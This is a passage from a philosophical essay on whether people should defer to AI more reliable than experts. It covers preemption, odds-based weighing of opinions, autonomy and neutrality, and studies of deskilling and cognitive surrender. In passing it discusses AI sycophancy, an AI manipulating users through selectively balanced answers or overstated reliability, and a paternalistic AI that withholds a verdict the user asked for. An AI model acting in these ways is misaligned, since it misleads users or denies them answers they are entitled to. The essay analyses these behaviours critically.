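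*Deference can entrench bad authorities.* Lackey argues that people raised among extremists will choose extremist authorities, and that preemption would then require them to discard the doubts that might free them. Jäger answers that extremists aren't authorities because they aren't in a better position to know the truth, but he admits that this doesn't help people who can't tell who is a real authority. Lange thinks AI makes the danger worse because AI systems also shape what people see and read, often without their noticing. People who relied on one system for both news and judgments might never see the evidence against it.

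Lackey also points to authorities who lie, such as a gynecologist who abused patients while presenting the abuse as medical care. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes. A patient with good reason to think her doctor is lying hasn't learned what the doctor believes, so she may use all her other evidence. This is a fair reply for human experts, whose conduct can reveal that they are lying. But users of an AI usually have only its outputs to judge by, so preemption is safe only to the extent that they have evidence that the AI reports what it finds.

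*The user is left with a belief but no reasons for it.* Under preemption, a layperson who had good reasons for a belief must stop basing the belief on them, which Jäger thinks looks like a step backward. Popowicz adds that it is psychologically implausible for someone to keep a reason in mind without being influenced by it. Zagzebski accepts the loss of reasons. She thinks that when people can't have both, they should prefer having more true beliefs to having beliefs that reflect all of their reasons. According to Lange, an AI makes the problem worse because it may return only an answer. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case influenced it most has given up their own reasons without gaining new ones.

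That describes a program that classifies scans better than it describes a chatbot, which will give a page of reasons that the user can examine, whether or not they produced its answer. Ross (2022) also points out in *AI and the expert* that laypeople are in the same position with human experts. A patient would need something like a doctor's training to follow the doctor's reasoning in full, and still acts reasonably in relying on it. A user's inability to follow an AI's reasoning is therefore no reason to treat the AI differently from a human expert. But other doctors can follow and correct a doctor's reasoning, while there may be nobody who can do this for an AI that has surpassed the experts, and that might be a reason to treat it differently.

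Preemption also leaves out a benefit that Jäger considers important. Good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons are good and where the others go wrong, not simply to replace them with the teacher's view. An AI that explains why the textbook argument can fail when employers have market power helps the user see this, while an AI that only reports 70% does not.

### Lange's rule and its exceptions

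Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which an AI's output is a contributory reason that the user adds to their own. In practice, the user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in the four situations that arose with Alexander's treaty forecasts: the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

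Despite the different labels, this view has much in common with Constantin and Grundmann's. On both views, a user with no special information should believe what the AI concluded, and a user who knows something the AI missed can use it. The views differ on reasons the AI has already considered, which a preemptionist ignores completely. If the AI is an authority, a balanced answer serves the user badly on either view, because a preemptionist gets no judgment to adopt and anyone else has to weigh the evidence without the AI's judgment, which is the strongest piece of it.

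As AI improves, the exception for overlooked evidence should shrink the most. Lange notes that users can give the AI their reasons and ask for an updated assessment. The café owner can tell it that the town's largest employer is about to close. If the estimate changes, the AI had probably missed this, and if it doesn't, the owner can ask why. But patients can't always put a sensation into words, and users don't always know which facts are relevant.

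Giving the AI evidence also helps only if it responds to evidence and not to pressure. Bell cites language models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a reason to ask when relying on them is justified. If the AI gives in only because a user has repeated an objection three times, the user has learned nothing about the minimum wage. An AI could also be too unwilling to change its answer. Jäger reports an argument by the philosopher Sarah Wright that authorities who applied preemption to themselves, treating their own belief as a replacement for everyone else's reasons, would become closed-minded.

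As AI becomes more reliable, it will conflict less often with comparably reliable human experts, because there will be fewer of them. Rival AIs will improve too, so the remaining conflicts will increasingly be between AIs. Because models share many of their errors, the lack of a dissenting AI should give a user little reassurance.

The requirement of a validated domain will matter less for questions whose answers become known, because developers can test their systems on more of them, but it will matter almost as much as it does now for contested questions. Nobody can validate an AI on the causal effects of minimum wages, so if those effects count as a separate domain, the rule never permits default deference about them. If the domain is all of labor economics, the rule might permit it once the AI predicts employment well. Whether the rule permits default deference on the minimum wage therefore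 depends on how broadly people define the domain, a choice that better AI doesn't settle.

As AI becomes more reliable, individuals will find it harder to detect recurring errors. A user who can check some answers will soon notice the mistakes of an AI that is wrong one time in twenty. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, they may never see a mistake, even if most of its errors concern a single subject. They will then depend on people who test AI systems on a large scale. Lange thinks this makes a purely epistemic case for human oversight, since somebody has to be able to notice when an exception applies. He thinks few current systems earn default deference. The closest include medical imaging tools with a narrow task, rigorous clinical validation and a way for clinicians to second-guess odd results.

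### How much the user's own view should count

Lange's rule doesn't give the user's own view a numerical weight. For yes/no questions, that weight can be calculated exactly under three simplifying assumptions: the AI and the user make mistakes independently, each is as reliable when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and both answers are equally likely before either judges (even prior odds).

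A source that is right with probability *p* then supports its answer with odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1. For a user who is right 70% of the time, they are 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. When the two agree, the odds multiply, and when they disagree, one divides by the other:

- If the user agrees with the AI, the odds that the AI is right are 19 × 2.33, or about 44 to 1, which is 98%.
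- If the user disagrees, they are 19 ÷ 2.33, or about 8 to 1, which is 89%.

The user's own view should affect how confident they are, but not which answer they accept. Someone who correctly combines their view with the AI's reaches the same verdicts as a preemptionist, so they are right equally often and do better only on confidence. A preemptionist who always believes the AI with 95% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.0475. A user who is 98% confident when their own view matches the AI's and 89% confident when it doesn't has a score of 0.0458, where lower is better.

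Under these assumptions, the track-record argument doesn't quite succeed. Overriding the AI's verdicts makes a user less accurate, as the third step claims, but it doesn't follow that the user should give their own reasons no weight. Popowicz's layperson would be right to move slightly from the authority's 78% if their reasons contained independent information. According to Jäger, the philosopher Katherine Dormandy makes a similar point about people who learn that an authority agrees with them. The authority's opinion together with an independent reason supports the belief better than the opinion alone. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also argue, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, that preemption is false given reasonable additional assumptions about reliability.

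But the gain from weighing one's own opinion correctly is tiny, and users get it only if they know how reliable they are. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90%. They will still accept the AI's verdicts, but when they disagree with one, they will give it only a 68% chance of being right. Their score worsens to about 0.060, a loss nearly eight times as large as the gain from weighing correctly. Even if they believe they are right only 80% of the time, they lose almost all of the gain. Few people have a record of how often they are right about economic policy, so most of them would lose little by ignoring their own general opinion on it. Preemption is therefore better as practical advice for laypeople than as a theory of what evidence supports.

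Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the AI has already considered everything behind the user's opinion, and judged it better than the user did, the opinion adds no information (Goldman's second factor is 1) and the user should stay at 95%. In that case the total evidence view leads to the same conclusion as preemption. This suggests that Constantin and Grundmann are right about the reasons an AI has already weighed, and their critics are right about the reasons it hasn't.

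### Several people against one AI

With more than two judges it is easier to add than to multiply, so each judge gets a weight of

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

With natural logarithms, the AI's weight is 2.94 and the weight of a person who is right 70% of the time is 0.85. A judge who does no better than chance has a weight of zero. The side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

| Independent people at 70%, all disagreeing with the AI | Chance that the AI is right |
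|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 22% |

If an AI is right 95% of the time and ordinary people are each right 70% of the time, four people who unanimously disagree with the AI outweigh it. The four must be everyone the user asked, because each person who agrees with the AI cancels out one who disagrees. Raising the AI's reliability to 99% increases the number needed only to six. Two independent experts who are each right 85% of the time are enough to outweigh the AI at 95%. If the AI is right only 75% of the time, as it might be on contested questions, two ordinary people are enough.

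Copies of one AI, like the followers of Goldman's guru, add no weight. If twenty conversations with one model all produce the same verdict, the total is still about 2.94. People who formed their opinions by asking the AI also add no weight.

### When the AI contradicts a field's consensus

If one of fifty economists who reject the AI's verdict has made a mistake, many of the others have probably made it too, because they learned from many of the same textbooks, use much of the same data and read one another's papers. Adding their weights as if they were independent therefore overstates the case against the AI. Even at only 0.85 each, the weights would total about 42, against the AI's 2.94. Adding them this way would make any large, unanimous field practically infallible, and such fields have sometimes been wrong.

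It is more sensible to treat the consensus as a single judge and ask how often consensuses of that kind have turned out to be right. If they are right 90% of the time, the consensus has a weight of 2.20, and an AI that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 68% chance of being right when the two disagree, as the disagreement formula also showed. If they are right 98% of the time, the weight is 3.89, and there is a 72% chance that the experts are right instead. Having more experts helps mainly by making the consensus more reliable, and adding experts stops helping once they all depend on the same data and methods. People should therefore trust the consensus that smoking causes cancer over an AI at 95%, but might reasonably trust the AI over a consensus that rests on a few studies with similar designs.

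If the AI shares most of the experts' mistakes, its rare disagreements with them deserve more trust than the 68% suggests. The AI also usually has information about the expert consensus. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the experts are wrong, having already taken their opinion into account. A user who lowers this to 60% because the experts disagree has counted their opinion twice. Preemptionists also accuse people who add their own reasons to an authority's of double counting. Jäger doubts that they can establish this in general, but the objection is plainly correct when the AI has already adjusted its figure. To combine the opinions properly, users need to know whether the AI's stated probability already takes the experts' opinion into account.

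The experts can also recheck their work, as the physicists did in the test by Chandra and colleagues. If economists found a flaw in the AI's argument, users would have a reason to reject the AI's verdict that didn't depend on how many economists disagreed with it. If the economists searched carefully and found no flaw, their old consensus would carry less weight, even if most of them still held it.

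On the minimum wage, some economists would probably accept the AI's choice of comparison and others wouldn't, so the field would remain divided, much as it is now. In the sum, experts of similar reliability on opposite sides largely cancel out, which leaves little to weigh against the AI's verdict. How far a user should believe the verdict would then depend mostly on how reliable the AI is on questions that divide the experts, which is the hardest kind of reliability to measure.

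## Whether the argument from autonomy survives

Even a user who ought to believe an AI's verdict about the minimum wage may wish the AI had left them to work the question out. The argument from autonomy turns this wish into a reason for neutrality:

1. People have a claim to reach their own conclusions.
2. A verdict from a far superior source displaces their reasoning.
3. A balanced answer does not.
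4. So a balanced answer respects them more.

Progress in AI can't refute this argument the way it can answer a worry about mistakes. If anything, progress helps it, because the more reliable the AI is, the less difference a user's own reasoning makes. Take a user who is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's. Combining the two opinions by their odds, as before, gives the confidence they should have in the AI's answer:

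| The AI is right | If the user agrees | If the user disagrees | Difference the user makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 87.5% | 56.3% | 31.2 points |
| 95% of the time | 97.8% | 89.1% | 8.7 points |
| 99% of the time | 99.6% | 97.7% | 1.9 points |

If an AI is right 75% of the time, users still have good reason to think the question through themselves. At 99%, they have little reason to if they only want a true belief. So as AI improves, its verdicts become more likely to displace users' reasoning, but users also lose more when it stays neutral.

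People can keep reasoning about a question, though, even when an AI's verdict determines what they conclude. Chess players still analyze positions for hours, although engines have outplayed every human for years. The near disappearance of "I don't know" among people with access to AI suggests that some people do stop reasoning, but a verdict doesn't force them to.

A balanced answer can still shape people's reasoning, because the AI decides which studies to mention and which positions to treat as serious. A user who reads that Dube finds almost no job losses from minimum wage increases and Neumark finds some, but who can't judge their methods, will probably settle on whatever they believed before. Nobody else is responsible for that conclusion, but the answer has done little to help the user reason their way to it.

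People's right to reach their own conclusions is a convincing reason not to bully them into a belief or hide evidence from them. But defendants' right to argue their own case in court doesn't require courts to ban lawyers. Similarly, someone who asks an AI for its verdict may be exercising their right to reach their own conclusions rather than giving it up.

Whether a verdict violates autonomy also depends on what autonomy means. It can mean reasoning without relying on others, deciding for oneself whom to rely on, or being free from manipulation, and AI that is more reliable than experts affects each differently.

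### Reasoning without relying on others

Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a self-reliant person as someone who "takes no one else's word for anything." People who admire this ideal often appeal to Kant's 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" Kant defines enlightenment as people's escape from self-imposed immaturity, which is the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He mocks people who let a book understand for them, a pastor be their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, and who reason, "I need not think, so long as I can pay." Some people use AI subscriptions in the same way, paying for a system to think for them.

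But Kant blames this immaturity on laziness and cowardice. Someone who asks an AI about the minimum wage because they have no payroll records and can't spend years studying econometrics doesn't lack courage. Two years later, in an essay on orientation in thinking, Kant accepted that a person who has never been to Rome can know from testimony that it exists. Joseph Shieber, whom Matheson and Lougheed cite, would limit Kant's advice to philosophical, moral and mathematical matters, which leaves out nearly every contested empirical question. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, goes further and argues that nobody can use the work of Kant, Plato, Descartes or Locke to defend the ideal of self-reliance.

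Relying on oneself for every belief was unworkable long before AI. John Hardwig wrote that if he tried to do so, he would end up with beliefs that were "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested." If AI surpasses the experts, people who rely only on themselves will give up even more accuracy.

A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Byerly (2013), in *The Special Value of Epistemic Self-Reliance*, argues that some valuable cognitive achievements require self-reliance, and that practicing it can be worthwhile even when relying on others would be a better way to reach the truth. This seems right. Someone who spends a month with the minimum-wage studies and works out a defensible answer has achieved something that a reader of the AI's verdict hasn't. That is a good reason for people not to look at the AI's answer too soon, but it isn't a reason for the AI to withhold it.

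### Governing whom one relies on

Most philosophers who now defend epistemic autonomy don't mean self-reliance. Matheson argues in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* that being autonomous means governing one's own beliefs, including the choice of whom to rely on, rather than being intellectually independent. Matheson traces the image of the lone thinker to Descartes. Matheson and Lougheed borrow an analogy from Allan Hazlett, in which a baseball fan climbs on a friend's shoulders to see whether a player has stolen second base. The fan depends completely on the friend but still decides for themselves what happened.

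Zagzebski thinks that governing oneself well can require deference. She argues that people can't test their own faculties without using them, so anyone who forms beliefs has to trust themselves to some degree. Other people have much the same faculties, so it would be inconsistent to trust only oneself. Some of them are better placed to find the truth about a given subject. If a person conscientiously judges that a belief taken from such a source is more likely to survive their later reflection than one they work out themselves, then by their own standards they should take it. Zagzebski concludes that "authority is entailed by autonomy." She thinks even a GPS system can be an authority.

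If this is right, an AI's verdicts become more useful to an autonomous person as the AI becomes more reliable. Someone who has studied the AI's record on employment questions but keeps their old opinion only because it is theirs governs their beliefs badly.

Neutrality can deprive users of information they need to govern their beliefs. In an exchange with Zagzebski, the philosopher Arnon Keren points out that a layperson who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgment, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski answers that the expert has this option too. A good authority sometimes advises people to believe a claim and sometimes tells them that the evidence is inconclusive, and the layperson does best to follow both kinds of advice. But a balanced answer reads like advice to suspend judgment, so if an AI gives one both when the evidence is evenly split and when it is 95% sure, users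 can't tell the two situations apart.

People who reflect on whether to defer won't always conclude that they should. In her review of Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Anne Baril objects that some people may best achieve the harmony Zagzebski describes by working out important beliefs for themselves, because understanding one's reasons on such matters is part of living well. Baril has mainly moral and religious beliefs in mind, but a factual question can matter in the same way to someone like a union organizer who has spent twenty years campaigning for higher wages. However, the organizer should decide whether a question matters in this way, and an AI that withholds its verdict from everyone makes that decision for them.

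### Freedom from manipulation

Matheson and Lougheed adopt Joseph Raz's idea that autonomy rules out coercion and manipulation. A manipulator changes what people believe by bypassing their judgment. An AI that states a verdict, a probability and its reasons doesn't bypass the user's judgment, because the user can see which conclusion it supports and can reject it.

An AI could manipulate users with an answer that looks balanced. It could pair the three strongest studies on one side with three weak ones on the other, write every sentence truthfully, and leave users convinced that they had weighed the evidence themselves. An AI with more knowledge than the experts would also be better at choosing which omission would change a user's mind. Greater ability therefore makes manipulation more dangerous whether or not the AI gives verdicts, and a neutrality policy may mostly make the manipulation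 harder to notice.

The AI's superiority also poses a subtler danger. In a chapter of the same collection, Javier González de Prado argues that people can use a consideration as a reason only if they trust their own competence to treat it as one. Someone who misleads them into doubting that competence, as a gaslighter does, takes away some of their reasons. An AI could do this to a café owner by implying that twenty years of watching the local trade taught the owner nothing useful. The AI can accurately say that it predicts employment in that town better than the owner if it does, but a false claim would deprive the owner of good evidence and probably some confidence. Developers who want to protect users from manipulation should therefore worry more about exaggerated claims of reliability than about the AI giving verdicts.

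### Judgment as something people need to exercise

None of this weakens the argument that judging is good for people, whatever conclusions they reach. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman draw on Aristotle to argue that people flourish by using reason well. This takes phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation, which people acquire only through practice. Someone who gets a call from a police charity has to consider whether the caller is honest, what they can afford this month and which other causes need the money. People become generous by repeatedly making such decisions well. If algorithms take over the decisions, people lose the practice, even if the algorithms decide more fairly, which Eisikovits and Feldman think is likely.

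They compare this to the case of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun, and Forer sentenced him to 11 months in jail but let him out during the day to work. She imposed the mandatory minimum when a higher court required it, and then resigned.

Eisikovits and Feldman admit that Aristotle's argument that humans have a function is disputed. They also consider the objection that people who suffer from bad judgments would rather have better outcomes than wiser judges. They reply that people value the ability to judge as well as its results, and that losing practice in one part of life may weaken judgment in others. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang disputes that this loss is inevitable and argues that, with the right accountability, artificial moral agents could help people cultivate phronesis.

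The argument has less force for factual questions. Forer lost the power to decide a sentence, whereas a judge who receives a laboratory's report on a fingerprint gives up only a question of fact and still has to decide what to do with the defendant. A voter who learns that a wage rise will probably cost few jobs still has to weigh those jobs against higher pay for everyone else. An AI's verdict takes away some practice in weighing evidence, and experiments would have to show how much skill people lose, but it leaves the practical judgment to the voter. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka makes a related argument that AI shouldn't take over high-stakes decisions even if it reaches the same conclusions as human experts, because the person affected deserves recognition from another human being. Her main examples are judges and doctors, and they depend on a relationship that doesn't exist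 when someone looks up how a wage rise affects jobs.

### Can people both judge and defer?

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku try to reconcile Eisikovits and Feldman with their critics. They describe the conflict as one between two principles and propose a third:

- *Epistemic fulfillment:* People should exercise their rational capacity as much as possible, because flourishing requires it.
- *Epistemic deference:* People should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, which is Bostrom's principle.
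- *Epistemic heed:* People should exercise their rational capacity as much as possible while paying careful attention to a superintelligence's opinion whenever possible.

To simplify the question, Tsai and Ku assume a perfect superintelligence that shares human values. A person who heeds this AI forms their own judgment before learning what the AI thinks and why. They then compare the two and decide with both in view, leaning toward the AI where it is clearly superior. A critic might call the extra thinking a waste if the AI is right anyway. Tsai and Ku answer that people who own cars still go for walks, because getting there quickly isn't always the point.

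The principle of fulfillment is too demanding. Flourishing also requires food, but that doesn't mean people should eat as much as possible. People also have limited time to think, and someone who takes the AI's word about job losses can spend the time they save considering whether the policy is fair.

It is unclear whether heed settles the conflict or only gives it a name. When the person and the AI agree, there is no conflict to settle. When they disagree, a perfect AI's superiority is always evident, so a person who heeds it should end up with the same belief as a person who defers to it. In effect, Tsai and Ku have the person think the question through, as the principle of fulfillment requires, but reach the conclusion that the principle of deference requires.

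That is a real settlement for someone who values exercising their judgment, but not for someone who wants their judgment to decide something. Forer could have worked out her own sentence for every defendant and then imposed the mandatory one, but it is hard to believe that she would have stayed on the bench to do that. Factual questions are different because a person's judgment was never supposed to decide the answer. The number of jobs a law eliminates, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone concludes about it. So "heed" works for empirical questions, at least when the AI is perfect. When the AI is imperfect, people also need to know how much weight to give each side, which "heed" doesn't specify.

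Heed is also incompatible with neutrality, since people can't heed an opinion the AI won't give. Tsai and Ku add that disagreeing with the AI helps people find where their own reasoning went wrong. Someone who reads only balanced answers gets plenty of practice weighing evidence but never learns whether they weighed it well. For questions that are never settled, a reliable AI's verdict might be the best correction they can get. But if the AI isn't reliable on such questions, its verdict could make their judgment worse.

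### Knowing that something is true and understanding why

A person can know that a wage rise to $9 eliminates few jobs without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills, writing about morality, describes understanding as abilities such as giving an explanation, following one, and drawing the right conclusion in similar cases. If a user knows the verdict and also understands that local employers had enough market power to hold wages down, they can see why the same law might eliminate more jobs in a city where forty restaurants compete for the same cooks. Zagzebski agrees that people can't get moral understanding from an authority's testimony alone, though she thinks others can help them toward it.

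Hills concludes that people who want moral understanding shouldn't simply take moral views from others, but this reasoning doesn't apply as well to facts. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites Guy Fletcher's observation that taking a moral view purely on someone else's word seems troubling in a way that relying on others for facts does not. Nobody thinks less of a museum visitor for taking an archaeologist's word about the age of a pot. Hills's account is also disputed on moral questions. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. If something similar holds for labor markets, understanding them differs less from reliably knowing what happens in them than Hills's view suggests.

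The strongest objection to using understanding as a reason for neutrality comes from a short blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013). The post accepts Hills's claim that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that people would therefore understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. An AI that withholds its verdict takes away a piece of knowledge and adds no understanding. Users might gain some understanding by thinking harder, but they can do that after seeing the verdict, and knowing the answer often helps, as when a student checks the back of the textbook and then looks for the step they got wrong. Many students, however, look up the answer and never attempt the problem, which is a reason for an AI to put effort into its explanations and perhaps to give them before the verdict.

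An AI that teaches well would remove much of the conflict between getting the truth and understanding it. How much it removes depends on whether people can understand its reasons. An AI might outperform economists by combining thousands of individually weak clues. Suppose it is 90% confident in a claim, but the reasons it can teach would justify only 70% confidence. A user who follows every step then understands the case for 70% confidence and relies on trust in the AI for the rest. This gap may grow as AI gets further ahead of human experts.

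### An oracle, a tutor and a silent adviser

People who used an oracle that was always right but never explained its answers would give up self-reliance on the questions they asked. They would keep control over their beliefs if they knew its record, and nobody could call its correct answers to their own questions manipulation. But they would get no understanding from it, so the oracle ought to be the strongest example for those who oppose verdicts.

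Even here, withholding the answer wouldn't help much. If the oracle said that a wage rise had eliminated 0.5% of low-wage jobs, economists could reject every model that implied 5% and look for the explanation among the rest. Some users would accept the answer without wondering about the reasons. They would understand less than an ideal user, but they probably wouldn't start reading labor economics if the oracle didn't answer.

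An AI tutor that gives its reasons before its conclusion gets users to think and shows them why the conclusion follows, but it can also steer them without their noticing. The classic example of such teaching is in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates questions an uneducated boy until the boy sees how to double the area of a square. The boy can check each step against the figure Socrates has drawn. A user whom an AI leads through a dozen questions about labor markets usually can't check the steps so easily, and may feel they have discovered a conclusion that the tutor chose before it began. In this respect the tutor is more dangerous than an oracle that simply gives its verdict, because the oracle's influence is obvious. The tutor could reduce the danger by telling users at the start that it has a view and by including the best reasons against that view.

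An adviser might know which side of a dispute is right but, when a user asks directly, reply with a survey of the positions because it thinks working out the answer will be good for the user. Most people would be furious with a doctor who had the biopsy result and answered "Is it cancer?" with the arguments for and against.

Matheson and Lougheed describe epistemic paternalism roughly as controlling another person's evidence and withholding some of it because that makes them more likely to reach the truth. Courts do this when they hide unduly prejudicial evidence from jurors. The silent adviser is also paternalistic, but it can't use the usual defense, which assumes that true belief is the main goal, because it withholds what is most likely to lead the user to the truth. It would have to argue that understanding or practice matters more, to a user who has just said that they want the answer.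 Teachers can withhold the solution to an exercise because their students signed up to learn how to solve it, but a user doesn't agree to that by asking a chatbot a question. In another chapter of the collection, Robert Mark Simpson argues that people who control information should consult the inquirers they want to help, which the silent adviser has refused to do.

An AI can withhold its view without being paternalistic. It may not know the answer, or its developers may fear that it would sway an election, and neither reason concerns the user's own good. Finnur Dellsén offers another such reason when he argues that people should sometimes think for themselves for the sake of others, because a consensus is more reliable if the people who share it didn't all copy the same source. An AI that withheld its view for this reason would be asking the user to do a public service, and should tell them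 so.

An AI doesn't override anyone's wishes by giving a balanced answer to a user who hasn't asked for a verdict. The argument from autonomy can support neutrality as a default for such users. But once someone asks directly what the AI thinks, respect for their autonomy is a reason to answer.

### What is left to govern

A defender of neutrality can reply that choosing whom to rely on means little if one can't assess what they say. T. M. Scanlon wrote that autonomous people may rely on others' judgment, but must be ready to give "independent reasons for thinking their judgment likely to be correct." Once AI surpasses the experts, both users and economists may be unable to give such reasons for a particular verdict on the minimum wage. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants could decide whether to trust the chatbot, but without feedback their decisions did not separate good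 advice from bad.

Zagzebski's test is also weak here. She wants beliefs that will survive conscientious reflection in the future, when people may have more evidence. But if a question is never settled, and the same AI supplies most of the later evidence, a false belief could survive a lifetime of reflection.

The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini understands intellectual autonomy as answerability, which involves responsibly forming, revising and sustaining beliefs in light of one's own reasons. A user who believes the AI's claim about job losses can perhaps answer for their trust in the AI, by describing its record and who tested it, but not for the claim itself. If they can't answer for that trust either, they are only repeating what they read.

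The defender is right that such a user has little control over what they believe, but a balanced answer gives them hardly any more. They can't tell whether the AI left out the most important study or treated a baseless theory as a serious one. They can check some individual claims, but they could still do so if the AI added a verdict.

Users would gain more control mostly from things outside the AI's answer. They need published tests of the AI by people who don't work for its developer, rival systems that don't share all its errors, and a way to see how its estimate changes if, say, California is left out. Catherine Elgin, also in the collection, thinks of autonomous people as jointly working out the standards for belief and justifying them to one another. Reliance on doctors already works somewhat like this. Few patients can evaluate a diagnosis, but they can get a second opinion, and licensing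 boards can remove incompetent doctors. A patient who would leave a doctor after a bad report from the board has some control over whom they trust, even though they couldn't have written the report. Users of AI would have the same kind of control if someone competent checked it and they had another source to turn to.

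## What reliance on AI does to human knowledge and skill

Outside testers can protect users only if some people can still judge an AI's work. Epistemic agency, the capacity to inquire, assess evidence and revise beliefs, can fade with disuse. Researchers can measure parts of it by taking the AI away and counting what people still find on their own, or by having the AI give wrong answers and counting how many people reject them. Marcoccia and colleagues measured another part by counting how often people were willing to say "I don't know."

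*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, distinguishes a narrow sense of epistemic agency, which people exercise over their own beliefs, from a broad sense, which also covers what a community knows and how it evaluates evidence. AI can affect the two differently. If a thousand economists consult the same AI, each may become more accurate while the profession becomes worse at finding the AI's mistakes.

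### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study comparing how well doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI before and after the centers introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the figures. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they still performed without AI (22.4%). If growing used to the AI caused the whole decline, then in about one in 17 of those later colonoscopies, the doctors missed adenomas they would have found before.

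But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the decline. A later trial in Norway found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

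| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after the AI. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' results could have declined modestly, though probably not as much as in Poland.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured how they did without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when AI was helping, a habit that could carry over to the next patient examined without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little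 to unlearn because they hardly relied on the AI, which didn't improve their results. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which may have hidden some loss of skill.

So the evidence that experts lose skill is weaker than the Polish figures alone suggest. It also concerns the skill of spotting things by eye, which differs from weighing arguments. For students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time they spent on math problems and how much they learned from solving them, a loss that calculators and search engines had not caused. A chatbot can decide what to calculate as well as do the arithmetic, while a calculator leaves that decision to the student.

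### Accepting wrong answers

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. They tested for it with questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

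In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions. Some worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others. Those with the chatbot consulted it a little more than half the time. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

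People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone (77 against 65 out of 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

These figures show surrender, but they don't show that people were worse off for it. If the chatbot had been right 40% of the time and people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have answered about 47% correctly, still slightly more than on their own. If it had been right 95% of the time, they would have answered about 69% correctly, far more than on their own but far less than if they had copied every answer. They would have fallen short of 95% mostly because they so often didn't consult the chatbot. A news report, *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender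 their cognition to llms* (2026), quotes the researchers' remark that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational," since relying on a statistically superior system can improve results.

### Overriding a better AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI helped where people were the better judges, but adding people tended to make the results worse where the AI was better.

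The third experiment by Shaw and Nave shows why. Some participants worked under ordinary conditions, while others earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. The people given rewards and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones. The last three rows of the table apply their rejection rates to more reliable AIs.

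| | Ordinary conditions | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| AI reliability above which overriding does net harm | 62% | 84% |
| Right answers lost per 1,000, if the AI is right 95% of the time | 118 | 74 |
| Mistakes corrected per 1,000, at most | 10 | 21 |

Even the people with rewards and feedback would lose more than three right answers for every mistake they corrected. The calculation favors them because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. It also assumes that people would reject advice just as often from an AI that was rarely wrong, which they probably wouldn't. People need more skill to justify overriding a more accurate AI.

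A user who never overrides an AI that is more reliable than human experts gets the best results for now, because intervening would add errors. But they also stop comparing its answers with their own, and without that practice they may lose the ability to notice and correct the AI's mistakes if it begins to fail.

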